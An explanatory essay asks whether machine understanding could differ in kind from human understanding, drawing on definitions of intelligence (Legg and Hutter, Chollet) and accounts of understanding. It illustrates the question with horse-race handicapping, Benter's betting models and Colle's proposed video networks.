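# Non-anthropocentric intelligence: can machine understanding differ in kind from human understanding?

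## What "non-anthropocentric intelligence" means, and what a difference in kind would be

A non-anthropocentric intelligence perceives, sorts and plans without taking human bodies, categories or habits as its frame of reference. Animals are the oldest candidates. Writers on artificial intelligence have taken up the idea because a computer program need not share a body or an evolutionary history with the people who build it. The idea raises the philosophical question of whether a machine could understand something in a way that differs in kind from human understanding, or whether the two can differ only in speed, scale and accuracy. The answer depends a good deal on what one means by "anthropocentric", "intelligence", "understanding" and "kind", all of which people use loosely.

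The phrase "non-anthropocentric Artificial Intelligence" appears in *What AI can do for horse-racing?* (Colle, 2022), a short preprint about betting. It surveys what image analysis, statistics and game theory might do for a sport in which algorithms already help set the odds. Pierre Colle is affiliated with Alezan AI, a racing-AI company, so he has a commercial interest in the future he describes. He complains that current AI is very anthropocentric, citing pose estimation (software that locates the limbs of a body in an image) and emotion recognition, both of which researchers had built only for humans. He proposes to train a neural network on race videos and "let the neural network decide what to look at". Training then determines which parts of the picture affect the forecast, without anyone telling the program to look at the ears or the stride.

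Colle thinks it feasible that AI will teach people how to look at horses without the bias they tend to project onto the animals. People can be taught only what they are able to learn, so he is predicting that a network will notice something first and that trainers and punters will then learn to see it too. He does not claim that it will grasp something about horses that people never could. He tentatively proposes a research programme, and reports no experiment in which a network has taught people anything.

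### Three senses of "anthropocentric"

The word covers three different complaints, and a system can escape one of them while remaining open to the others.

One complaint is that people judge intelligence by human standards. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, call IQ tests "very anthropocentric" because even a broad test covers only the abilities that people consider important in people. Animal research has the same problem. Hoffmann (2023), in *Fighting human hubris*, recounts that octopuses are rather slow to learn to navigate mazes and unscrew jars in experiments. Yet some captive octopuses seem to work out within minutes that they can put out a bright aquarium light by squirting water at it. One explanation is that the experimental tasks didn't motivate the octopuses, so their poor scores reflected the tasks as much as their ability.

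In another sense, a field is anthropocentric if it studies only humans. Colle uses the word this way when he objects to pose estimation that covers only humans. This fault is the easiest to fix, because researchers can collect pictures of other animals, such as horses.

The third complaint is that the categories come from people. A program can analyse only horses and still sort them into categories that people chose, such as "relaxed", "excited" and "anxious". Colle hopes to remove this kind of bias, but adding more horses to the data will not remove it if people keep supplying the labels.

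The second and third complaints, about subject matter and categories, would not apply to Colle's imagined network, but the first still would. The network would derive its own cues from observations of horses, yet people would still judge it by how well it predicted the result of a contest that people invented and bet on.

Anthropomorphism is a different mistake from anthropocentrism. It means ascribing human traits to something that is not human. The stock example is Clever Hans, a German horse of the early twentieth century whose admirers believed he could do arithmetic when he was responding to small movements by his questioners. Hoffmann lists Hans among the ways of misreading animals, and also describes the opposite error of underrating what animals do, with the body language of horses as one example. Anthropocentrism does not require anthropomorphism. For example, a dealer who values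 a horse purely by its usefulness to riders takes human beings as the measure without ascribing any human trait to the horse.

Not every comparison between machines and people is a mistake. In his lecture *After Alignment* (2023), the philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton attacks the demand that an AI should think the way people imagine they think, which he calls shallow anthropomorphism. He thinks this demand distracts people from a deeper likeness between AI systems and brains, for instance that both work by making one prediction after another. If he is right, a machine could have non-anthropocentric categories and still resemble a brain in how it works.

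### Defining intelligence with and without people

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to construct a measure of intelligence that doesn't refer to humans. They condensed what psychologists' definitions had in common into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that receives signals and acts on them, such as a person, a rat or a program. An environment is whatever the agent interacts with. It gives the agent observations and a reward, which is a number that shows how well the agent is doing.

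In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and an agent guesses how many will land heads, keeping the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right in half the rounds. If the coins are bent, another guess may be right more often, and an agent that keeps count will find this out.

The formal definition adds up an agent's performance over every environment of this general type:

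$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols mean the following.

- π (pi) is the agent whose intelligence is in question.
- μ (mu) is a single environment, and E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, averaged over whatever chance is involved.
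- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A long string of random digits has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will produce it.
- 2 to the power −K(μ) is the weight the environment receives. Each additional bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
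- Σ (sigma) is the instruction to add up the weighted rewards, and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The weighting builds in Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. Legg and Hutter point out that a certain fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. People reject it because it is needlessly complicated, and the formula favours agents that do the same.

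On this measure, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it earns reward in chess and almost nowhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward would score higher. Legg and Hutter are also unsure how well a human would do. Much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and they suggest that people might not score very far above some learning algorithms, a result that a human-centred test could hardly produce.

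However, nobody can calculate the score. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) attributes this to the halting problem. No general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, so none can find the shortest program for every case. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter agree, but reply that a definition need not also be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence in a similarly uncomputable way and use partial tests.

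The formula also depends on a human choice. "Shortest program" means shortest on a particular reference machine, which somebody has to pick. Switching to another machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for any reasonable choice. But the simplest environments carry most of the weight, and a shift of even five bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 32.

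The AI researcher François Chollet rejects the idea of an absolute scale of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he writes that "an anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary" (Chollet, 2019). He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who do well at running, swimming or climbing tend to do well at the others, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness. But even the fittest athlete could not function on the surface of Venus. Human bodies can cope with far more than the savanna where they evolved, yet they are still highly specialised. Chollet thinks the same is true of minds. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when looking for the longest route they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point. They also handle shape-packing puzzles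 well in two dimensions, much less well in three, and virtually not at all in four.

Chollet reasons that if human intelligence is itself local, any measure of intelligence has to name the range of tasks it applies to, and researchers can currently approach only the human range in a meaningful way. Within that range, he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. These qualifications matter because a program with unlimited examples could master any video game by doing little more than looking up the most similar case it has already processed. A fair comparison therefore starts people and machines from similar knowledge. Chollet takes his list of this knowledge from developmental psychology, which finds that infants seem to come equipped with expectations about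 objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. His test, a set of abstract grid puzzles named ARC, is supposed to draw on these expectations and on nothing a person has to learn at school.

Others have questioned whether this captures intelligence as a whole. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that the puzzles measure only an aptitude for such puzzles, though it considers the defenders' reply reasonable: the puzzles are diverse and easy for people, so failure reveals a real gap. One reason to measure efficiency comes from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of attempts on the puzzles, which reports that systems with similar accuracy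 differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, a difference that accuracy scores alone would not show.

Chollet has the stronger argument on the practical question, because anyone who turns the universal formula into a test must choose a finite sample of environments, and people will do the choosing. But his argument is about what researchers can measure, and he explicitly does not deny that an intelligence very different from the human one could exist or have value. People might overlook such an intelligence because, as he notes, they are slow to credit intelligence to behaviour that does not resemble their own, such as the camouflage of an octopus. Legg and Hutter show that intelligence can be defined without mentioning people, but their formula cannot represent a difference in kind. It gives each agent a single number, and two agents with the same number might succeed in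 different environments, or in the same ones by entirely different means.

### What understanding adds

Legg and Hutter, replying to the philosopher John Searle, argue that whether a successful agent also understands matters only to the extent that understanding affects measurable performance. Philosophers usually use "understanding" more specifically, to mean grasping how the parts of a subject fit together. In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) quote the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that to grasp the meaning of a thing is to see how it relates to other things: what causes it, what follows from it and what one can do with it.

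Prediction is getting the outcome right, whether or not one grasps what produces it. Someone with a tide table can give the time of high water for any day this year, probably more accurately than someone who knows that the moon's gravity raises the tides. But the second person can work out roughly what would happen if the moon were closer or if engineers built a barrage across the estuary. Answering those questions takes a grasp of how the tides depend on their causes, and the table contains only outcomes. Conversely, a geologist may understand very well why a fault produces earthquakes but be unable to predict when the next one will happen.

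Understanding differs from knowledge too. A child whose teacher says that the moon causes the tides knows something true, but she may not understand why most coasts get two high tides a day, or why some tides are higher than others. People can learn a single fact by being told it, whereas understanding involves a body of facts, comes in degrees, and is much harder to convey in a sentence. This difference bears on Colle's hope that AI will teach people about horses. If a network's output established that a certain movement of the neck precedes a poor race, trainers would know something new, but to understand it they would need to see how the movement relates to the running.

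Philosophers disagree about whether an account must be true to provide understanding. A medieval astronomer who placed the earth at the centre of the heavens had a connected account of the planets and could use it to make decent predictions and answer what-if questions. Philosophers who require truth would say that he understood a theory but not the planets. Others answer that this standard would rule out much of science. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that exert no forces on one another, which is false of every real gas, yet learning it helps physics students understand gases better. A common compromise is to require that the central claims be true while allowing useful falsehoods in the less central ones. The same issue will arise for machines, since a network's representation of a subject might be coherent and productive but wrong.

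Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose the same test of understanding for people and machines. Given a set of questions that defines a subject, an agent's answers must be good on average (a mark of 0.7 out of 1, say) and almost never ridiculous (fewer than one answer in a thousand). Explanations justify extra confidence, because someone who can explain one answer can normally answer many similar questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham contrast their single framework with the conclusion of Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, who surveyed the debate in 2023 and thought that researchers would need to define "different modes of understanding". If humans write the questions and mark the answers, however, the test would miss any understanding that showed only in answers to questions no human would think of asking.

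### Networks, language models and features

Colle's proposal depends on a machine arriving at categories that nobody gave it. Neural networks make this conceivable. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a set of numbers, billions of them in a large network, instead of on rules written by a programmer. In training, the network is shown examples and its numbers are adjusted little by little so that its outputs come closer to the desired ones. Although engineers know exactly what arithmetic the network performs, they usually cannot say what any particular number is for.

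A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. These pieces, called tokens, are often fragments with no meaning of their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Developers usually then train the model further to follow instructions, give answers that people prefer and work through problems in steps.

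A feature is a pattern inside a network that stands for some property of the input and affects the output. Keller and Eisenmann explain that when a language model processes the word "bat", its internal representation may at first include features related to both sport and animals. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, the animal features may drop away. Any reader would recognise sport and animals as categories, but the training procedure does not require features to match familiar categories. It keeps whatever patterns improve the predictions, and some of them may match no word in any language.

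### Four ways to differ

A machine's understanding might differ from a person's in what it takes in, how it computes, what categories it uses, or whether it extends to things no human could grasp.

Differences of **input** are the most familiar. A dog can smell which other dogs have passed a lamppost, but its owner can't. Language models have gaps of this kind. In one psychological test, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what she believes is inside. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, an older model, GPT-3.5, often failed to take this into account. Keller and Eisenmann describe later work that attributed many such errors to a model trained only on text never having seen a transparent bag. Explaining in words what transparency implies removed many of the errors.

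Two systems differ in **method** when they reach an answer in different ways. A shopper adds up the bill in her head by rounding each price, the till adds it up in binary, and both arrive at the same total. Cognitive scientists often follow David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses and the material that carries out the procedure. The standard example in AI is chess. Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of moves, a method that Chollet thinks has nothing to do with human thought. Psychologists had once supposed that playing chess well required planning, learning and much of the rest of human reasoning.

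Two minds that differ in their **concepts** take in the same things but sort them differently. A cook classes the tomato as a vegetable, while a botanist classes it as a berry. A neural network might sort horses by a combination of gait and posture that no trainer has named.

A difference of **reach** is the most radical. A dog can learn when its owner comes home from work, but it can never learn what a mortgage is. Similarly, some machine might understand things that people could never learn.

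A difference in input alone rarely persuades anyone that two intelligences differ in kind. People cannot see infrared light, for example, but a thermal camera turns it into colours they can see. Differences in both input and method may not be enough either. The octopus, whose last common ancestor with humans lived some 600 million years ago, has most of its nerve cells in its arms, and an arm can taste, touch and move without direction from the brain. In one experiment, octopuses had to reach for food through a transparent maze that took the arm out of the water, where it lost its chemical guidance. Most succeeded by using their eyes to guide the arm. Hoffmann takes animals like this as evidence that intelligence has several forms. A sceptic can answer that the octopus was solving a problem anyone would recognise, even if its body and nervous system are unusual.

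Whether a system's method matters depends on what one thinks understanding is. Legg and Hutter say they would give full credit to a giant table of ready-made answers if it performed well enough. On the philosophers' account, such a table grasps no connections, so a person would understand and the table would not. That would be a difference in kind, but only between having understanding and lacking it. A second kind of understanding would require an unfamiliar method that itself captures how the parts of a subject are connected, in a form that people do not use.

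The argument is hardest to settle when it concerns concepts. Learning a concept's definition is very different from thinking with the concept. Someone who has to apply a rule to see that two horses are alike will not ask the questions that occur to someone who sees the likeness at once. But if practice closes this gap, the case for a difference in kind is weaker. The machine may then have only added to our vocabulary, with categories that people can learn as easily as cooks learn what botanists mean by "berry".

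Reach has the strongest claim to be a difference in kind, but it is also the hardest to establish. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers in one's head takes great effort, but pencil and paper remove the difficulty, and mathematicians calculate in four dimensions that they cannot picture. Chollet thinks tools and collaboration extend human abilities step by step but never make them universal, so some things could stay out of reach. Bratton uses the term "epistemic overhang" for the possibility that AI may discover things that human science has difficulty absorbing. But even decades of failure to understand something would not prove that nobody ever could. If people cannot follow what a machine has grasped, they can also judge its understanding only by its results, and good results might come from prediction alone.

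Colle's hope requires a network to have concepts that differ from ours but that humans can still understand. If what it picked up about horses were beyond human understanding, no trainer could learn it.

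## How people and machines read a horse race

Horse racing is good for comparing human and machine judgement because every race produces a finishing order, the same horses run repeatedly, and thousands of people record their opinions beforehand by betting. Colle's video network is still a proposal, but handicappers have estimated horses' chances before races for generations, and gamblers have used computer models to do the same since the 1980s.

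### What expert handicappers do

Handicappers study both the animals and the printed records. At Gulfstream Park in Florida, Roeder (2023), in *Winning Edge*, met one regular who relied on knowing the trainers and jockeys, and another who had picked a horse because she was wagging her tail, which he took to mean she was ready to run. Nearly everyone also carried a racing paper or programme. Roeder estimates that the *Daily Racing Form* prints a couple of thousand data points for an average race, including each horse's age, parents, sale price and position at several stages of past races.

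Ceci and Liker found in *A Day at the Races* that regular racegoers pick winners by extremely complex reasoning about many variables at once, even though some of them had low IQ scores. Such reasoning can weigh each fact in light of the others, rather than just add up points for and against a horse. For example, a horse that finished fourth after losing ground by running wide around a bend may be more impressive than one that won against weak opponents. A handicapper who reasons like this has some grasp of how the parts of a race fit together.

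That grasp seems to be tied to racing. Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn report in *A day at the stock market* that knowledge of this sort does not carry over to unfamiliar situations until someone points out the similarities. They also conclude from the racetrack study that the ability to do complex mental tasks in real life does not depend on IQ. This is a strong conclusion to draw from people who have chosen to spend their time at the track. Neuroscience News' *Men With Higher IQ More Likely to Bet on Horse Racing* describes an analysis of conscripts' test scores, in which men with higher IQs were more likely to bet on horses, spent more on it and chose more complex bets. These findings don't measure skill, but they suggest that IQ affects who goes racing. If people with low scores become regulars only when they have a gift for handicapping, a study of regulars could find no link between IQ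 and skill even if there is one in the general population.

Being able to reason about many variables doesn't mean that having more of them helps. The psychologist Paul Slovic described an experiment on this to finance researchers in a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. He attributed people's failure to stick to their chosen policies to random error and systematic bias in their thinking. *Do You Really Need More Information* (1999), a chapter for CIA analysts from the Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes the experiment's procedure.

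Eight experienced handicappers looked at a list of 88 variables from racing papers, such as the weight a horse would carry and the number of days since its last race. Each chose the five variables he would most want to have, then the 10, 20 and 40 he would most want. The researchers then gave them data on 40 past races, having removed anything that would identify the horses. The handicappers predicted the first five finishers in each race four times, with 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables, and stated their confidence each time.

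Each race had ten horses, so a random guess would pick the winner 10% of the time. Collins reports in *Additional information* that handicappers with five items picked the winner 17% of the time and expected to be right 19% of the time, so their confidence was about right. Their accuracy was still 17% with ten items and with 40, but their confidence rose to 24% with ten items and above 30% with 40.

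Individually, three handicappers became less accurate as they received more information, two improved and three stayed about the same. The study was small. At 17% accuracy over 40 races, each handicapper picked about seven winners on average, so the study could easily have missed a gain of one or two percentage points, which would matter to a gambler. But a gain that small would not have justified the rise in confidence, which was more than ten points. The handicappers also became less consistent. In a passage of the talk reproduced in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), Slovic reports that they often changed their rankings when they judged a race a second time, and did so more when they had more information.

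These results are compatible with what Ceci and Liker found, because someone can combine a handful of facts in a complicated way and gain nothing from thirty more. Slovic also measured how often the handicappers were right, whereas Ceci and Liker described how racegoers reason, and complicated reasoning may still be wrong. Slovic's handicappers had only the printed figures and couldn't look at the horses or hear stable gossip, so the experiment left out part of their skill.

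Experts describe their own reasoning poorly, so it is also hard to find out how they reach their judgements. The Center for the Study of Intelligence reviews experiments in which researchers fitted an equation to an expert's decisions and compared it with the expert's own account. In one, stock market analysts predicted price rises for 50 securities and then said how much weight they had given each figure. In such studies the equation invariably described the expert's decisions better than the expert did. Experts thought they were using many variables when a few largely determined their decisions. A handicapper's explanation may therefore be inaccurate too, which is relevant to the common objection that a neural network cannot explain its answers.

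### Turning racing records into probabilities

A horse's raw time is a poor guide to how it would do elsewhere, because tracks differ in surface, depth and moisture, and races differ in distance. In the early 1970s the American racing writer Andrew Beyer used a pencil and a small calculator to estimate how fast or slow each track had been, and adjusted the times to match. His "speed figures" gave punters one number for comparing a horse in California with one in Florida. He told Roeder that the mathematics was high school algebra at best. Other gamblers learned the method from his books, which eroded his own advantage, and the *Daily Racing Form* now prints his figures beside every past race. Punters learned a new way to look at horses' records from Beyer, as Colle expects people to learn from AI.

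A "fundamental" model combines many such quantities into a single probability for each horse. It is fundamental in the sense that it works from facts about the horse, the jockey and the race, and ignores the betting. A common version, the multinomial logit, has two steps. It first gives each horse a score, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$s_i = w_1 x_{i1} + w_2 x_{i2} + \dots \qquad\qquad f_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

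Each x is a fact about horse i, such as its best recent speed figure, and each w is the weight the model gives to that type of fact. The exponential function turns every score into a positive number, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the exponentials for three horses A, B and C are 2, 2 and 1. The total is 5, so their chances of winning are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. A computer sets the weights by searching for the values that would have given the highest probabilities to the winners of past races.

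*Searching for Positive Returns at the Track* fitted a model of this type to 200 races, using characteristics of the horses and jockeys, several features of each race, and the finishing order behind the winner. The usual method for including that order is to remove the winner and treat the runner-up as the winner of a race among the rest, so that each race provides several results to learn from. In the three-horse example, the chance that A wins with B second is 0.40 × 0.40/0.60, or about 0.27. Colle similarly points out that a neural network that learns only to separate winners from losers ignores the remaining order and the distances between the horses at the line.

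The best-known model belonged to William Benter, who bet in Hong Kong. Benter's *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (1994) reports significant positive results over five years of actual betting, and Roeder puts the winnings of Benter and his team in the 1990s at close to a billion dollars. According to a press account in FlowingData's *using statistical models to win almost a 1b in horse race gambling* (2018), the model monitored only about 20 inputs, half as many as Slovic's handicappers had at the end of his experiment. But a computer could test each of Benter's inputs against past results and weight it accordingly. It would also apply the same weights every time, whereas the handicappers contradicted themselves from one attempt to the next.

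According to the same account, Benter became convinced that temperature affected how horses raced. He travelled to England, where an archive held old weather records for Hong Kong, and copied out years of figures by hand. When he added them to the model, they had no effect on its predictions. A handicapper without a model might have kept believing the same hunch. Benter could use his model to correct his beliefs about horses, but only by testing ideas he had thought of against data he had found.

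Newer methods leave more of this work to the computer. Galekwa, Tshimula and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Sports Betting*, mention racing models that use XGBoost, a program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. These trees can pick up from race results that carrying extra weight matters more over a long distance, whereas a weighted sum can express this only if someone includes a term for it. In this respect the trees are closer to the reasoning Ceci and Liker attributed to racegoers, but people usually still choose the variables.

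### Combining the model with the crowd

In American horse racing, people bet against one another under the parimutuel system. The track pools the money bet on a race, keeps around 20%, and divides the rest among those who backed the winner. The share of the money on each horse serves as a forecast. If half the pool is on horse A, the crowd has in effect given A a 50% chance of winning.

Benter's report describes a logit-based technique for combining a fundamental model's probabilities with the crowd's, together with a measure of how much the combination improves matters. A logit combination of this type has the form

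$$c_i = \frac{f_i^{\,a}\; p_i^{\,b}}{\sum_j f_j^{\,a}\; p_j^{\,b}}$$

Here f is the model's probability for a horse, p is the crowd's, and c is the combined probability. The exponents a and b control how much each forecast counts. The formula gives the model's forecast when a is 1 and b is 0, and the crowd's when a is 0 and b is 1.

Suppose the model gives horses A, B and C chances of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, while the crowd gives them 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. With both exponents at 0.5, the formula multiplies the two probabilities for each horse and takes the square root. This gives 0.447 for A, 0.346 for B and 0.200 for C, which add up to 0.994. Dividing each number by that total gives the combined chances in the table. The payouts are based on a track that keeps 20% of the pool and a bet too small to change the odds.

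| Horse | Model | Crowd | Combined | Payout on a winning $1 bet | Expected payout if the model is right | Expected payout if the combination is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | $1.60 | $0.64 | $0.72 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | $2.67 | $1.07 | $0.93 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | $4.00 | $0.80 | $0.81 |

A gambler who trusted the model alone would back B and expect to make seven cents on the dollar. If the combined estimate is closer to the truth, that bet loses seven cents on average. Roeder reports that the largest computerised bettors typically get about 10% of their stakes back from the tracks as a volume discount. A rebate of ten cents on the dollar would turn the loss on B into an average gain of three cents. An executive at the *Daily Racing Form*'s publisher told Roeder that in the real market, a computer betting by itself could roughly break even, but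 consistently large profits depended on the rebates.

A gambler chooses the exponents a and b by checking them against past races. If B wins the race in the table, the model gave the winner a probability of 0.40, the crowd gave it 0.30 and the combination gave it 0.35. One race provides very little evidence, so the computer multiplies the winners' probabilities over many races and finds the values of a and b that make the product largest. On those races, the best combination cannot do worse than the model or the crowd alone, because the formula includes both as special cases. The gambler therefore also needs to test it on races that were not used to choose a and b.

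A value of b above zero suggests that the crowd knows something that the model lacks. Among horses to which the model gives a 20% chance, the favourites would win no more often than the outsiders if the odds held no additional information. If the favourites do win more often, the fitted value of b will generally be above zero. Some punters may have noticed that a horse looked lame in the parade ring or heard that its stable was confident, or the crowd may have weighed the same records better than the model did. b can also be above zero because averaging two imperfect estimates tends to help when their errors differ. By the same reasoning, a value of a above zero suggests that the model captures something that the crowd missed or undervalued, and Benter notes that his results can count as evidence that the betting market was inefficient.

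Professional syndicates still rely on the public in this way. David Bernsen, who manages a group of computerised bettors, told Roeder that they bet as late as possible because they "need the public's input", and called the general public the best predictor of the win pool. The group's methods are secret and Bernsen has a business interest in defending them, but his account fits the formula, which requires the crowd's final opinion.

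Other betting systems use only the crowd's opinion. *Fundamental vs technical in handicapping* (Humbert X., 2025) quotes Benter as saying that the best-documented profitable systems have generally been "technical", meaning that they mainly use the public odds and don't try to predict performance from facts about the horses. For instance, a program might detect that the bets on a horse to win imply a better chance than the bets on it to finish first or second. It could make money without any data about the horses, so profit alone is poor evidence that a system understands racing.

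Accurate probabilities also matter more to a gambler than how often the top pick wins. A forecaster is well calibrated if horses given a 30% chance win about 30% of the time. Galekwa and colleagues cite a study of sports betting in which choosing models for their calibration produced average returns almost 70% higher than choosing them for their accuracy. Slovic's handicappers were well calibrated with five items of information but badly calibrated with 40.

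Computerised bettors account for a growing share of the money bet on horses. Roeder found that members of one club for such bettors had raised their share in California from 3% to 30% in about 15 years. Nationally, the figure for all computerised bettors is as much as a third. The final odds now include the output of other people's models, so a fitted value of b measures the contributions of both people and rival programs.

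Firms that sell software to ordinary punters claim that people still have something to add. Scotty McKeever, who founded EquinEdge, an app that gives each horse a probability of winning, says he doesn't want his customers to follow it blindly. Marc Attenberg of the *Daily Racing Form*'s publisher says that some of what happens at the track does not show up in the algorithm. Both men need customers who enjoy handicapping, and neither offered figures. Roeder tried McKeever's app, doubling $100 in under half an hour and losing all of it the following night, but the trial was too short to show whether the app works.

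### From printed records to video

Colle wants to move from records about horses to pictures of them, partly because most racehorses run only 15 to 30 times in their lives, which leaves few records of each. France has about 10,000 thoroughbreds in training, and most of them never race each other, so a model has to compare them through shared opponents. Ten runners with ten past races each, against fields of ten, make 1,000 entries. Looking up the past races of all those opponents in the same way makes 100,000, the number Colle gives. A network would have to learn from all these entries even though each horse appears in only a few of them.

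Video adds information about the animal itself. One way to use it is to measure what people already consider important. Colle lists signs that professional punters already watch: leg position, stride frequency, use of the whip, ear direction, and how willingly a horse enters the starting gate.

He would also like to automate a nervousness scale that researchers used to study how well horses and riders suited each other. On this scale of 0 to 10, a horse that scores 0 is completely relaxed, with a relaxed neck and normal strides. At 5 it is moderately excited, with its ears forward and its neck raised, and looks sideways at an object. At 10 it is very anxious and flees from the object at a trot or gallop. The original study covered 16 horses and 21 riders, but software could score thousands of horses from race broadcasts.

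However, people would still have supplied the categories. They designed the scale for riding horses confronted with unfamiliar objects, and forward-pointing ears might mean something else in a horse about to race. A network that learned to reproduce the scores perfectly would also reproduce any errors this caused.

Colle's more radical proposal, the network that predicts results directly from race videos, would not use the scale. Researchers would then use visualisation methods, which trace a network's output back to the parts of the image that affected it most, to check whether the ears had influenced the prediction. If some movement of the shoulder had influenced it instead, trainers would know to watch the shoulder.

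Practical obstacles include broadcasts that keep switching between cameras and horses that hide one another when they run side by side. Software that works in a laboratory can also fail in odd ways outside it. Colle cites an automatic camera at a football match that repeatedly mistook a bald head for the ball.

A more serious difficulty is that a race video shows more than horses. Jockeys wear the owner's colours, and a network could learn to favour the colours of successful stables. Colle suggests that a horse's grooming may reveal whether the owner expects to show it off, and proposes using this in a forecast. The forecast might well improve, but it would be based on what people think of the horse, much as Clever Hans took his answers from his questioners. If a visualisation highlighted the mane, researchers still could not tell whether the network had responded to the neck muscles or to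 the plaits. They could test this by covering the colours and the plaits in the video and checking whether the forecasts got worse.

Researchers could also test the video network by adding its probability to the formula for combining forecasts, with its own exponent, alongside the fundamental model and the odds. The odds already reflect whatever punters noticed in the parade ring and at the starting gate, so if the new exponent stayed clearly above zero on fresh races, the network would probably have picked up something the crowd had missed or undervalued. This would be evidence for Colle's hope that a network can see in horses what people overlook. It wouldn't show that the network had a new concept, because the network might have measured a familiar one, such as stride length, more precisely than the human eye can.

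### Separating the rider from the horse

A race also involves tactics. In championship 1,500-metre running, when athletes start their final sprint depends on how fast the earlier laps were. Horse races seem to be more like the human 400 or 800 metres, where the winner is often the one who slows down least at the end. Horses can also save energy by running behind others, and one study that Colle cites found that their average speed rose with the share of the race they spent sheltered this way. Human runners make their own tactical choices, but in a horse race the rider makes most of them and the horse does the running, so a spectator cannot easily tell which of them deserves the credit.

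Colle proposes to separate the rider's contribution from the horse's with a model of how each horse typically behaves. The model would predict the horse's next move from its past races and the current situation, and software would compare the prediction with what the horse did. Colle interprets the unexpected moves as tactical. If tactics come from the rider, these moves show what the rider contributed.

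Colle connects this with Claude Shannon's theory of information, in which an event carries more information the less probable it was. A move that the model gave a 1 in 2 chance carries one bit, and one that it gave a 1 in 64 chance carries six. Software could use this measure to find the moments that matter in a race. Analysts currently cut races into fixed sectors, such as the first and last 400 metres. Colle would replace these with stretches identified by the model, so that a sudden move halfway round the bend is not split between two sectors.

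Suppose a horse usually takes 25 seconds over a particular 400-metre stretch and today takes 23.5. On Colle's reading, the rider decided to attack, but the horse may instead have bolted in fright, had firmer ground than usual, or got clear of a rival that had been blocking it. The gap between forecast and result includes the effects of everything the model left out, as well as the model's own errors, which may be large with only 15 to 30 races per horse.

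Another problem is that a horse's record already includes the effects of its past riders' decisions. If the same patient jockey has always held a horse back until the final straight, the model will attribute the late finish to the horse rather than to the jockey's skill. A new jockey who lets the horse run will then appear to be doing something brilliant or reckless. More generally, the method credits riders only for what it can't predict, so a rider who reliably does the right thing becomes predictable and gets no credit.

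Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing the same horse under different riders, and the same rider on different horses. Colle similarly proposes describing every horse and rider by a "temperament vector", a list of numbers that a network would learn from race videos. Comparing a horse's list with a rider's would score how well they suit each other, even if they had never raced together. He thinks the same numbers might help match horses and riders in show jumping, where there is less data. However, owners and trainers do not pair horses with riders at random. If the best jockeys get the best horses, a model can easily attribute the merits of one to the other.

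The proposal also rests on the anthropocentric assumption that a horse's regular behaviour is its nature and any departure from it is a human decision. Horses can make decisions too, for instance when they refuse to pass a rival or shy away from a noisy crowd. A model that attributes every surprise to the rider could never learn this from any amount of video.

### Where the systems differ, and what stays human

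The systems differ from one another in input, method and concepts:

| System | Input | Method | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert handicapper | Printed records, the look of the horse, talk at the track | Judgement that the expert can only partly describe | The shared vocabulary of racing |
| Benter's type of model | Measured facts about horse, jockey and race, plus the odds | Fixed weights applied the same way every time | Chosen by people |
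| Colle's video network (proposed) | Race videos and results | Patterns learned in training | Possibly unfamiliar |
| Colle's model of horse and rider (proposed) | Past behaviour and movements during the race | Comparison of expected and actual moves | "Habit" and "tactic" from people, temperament vectors from training |

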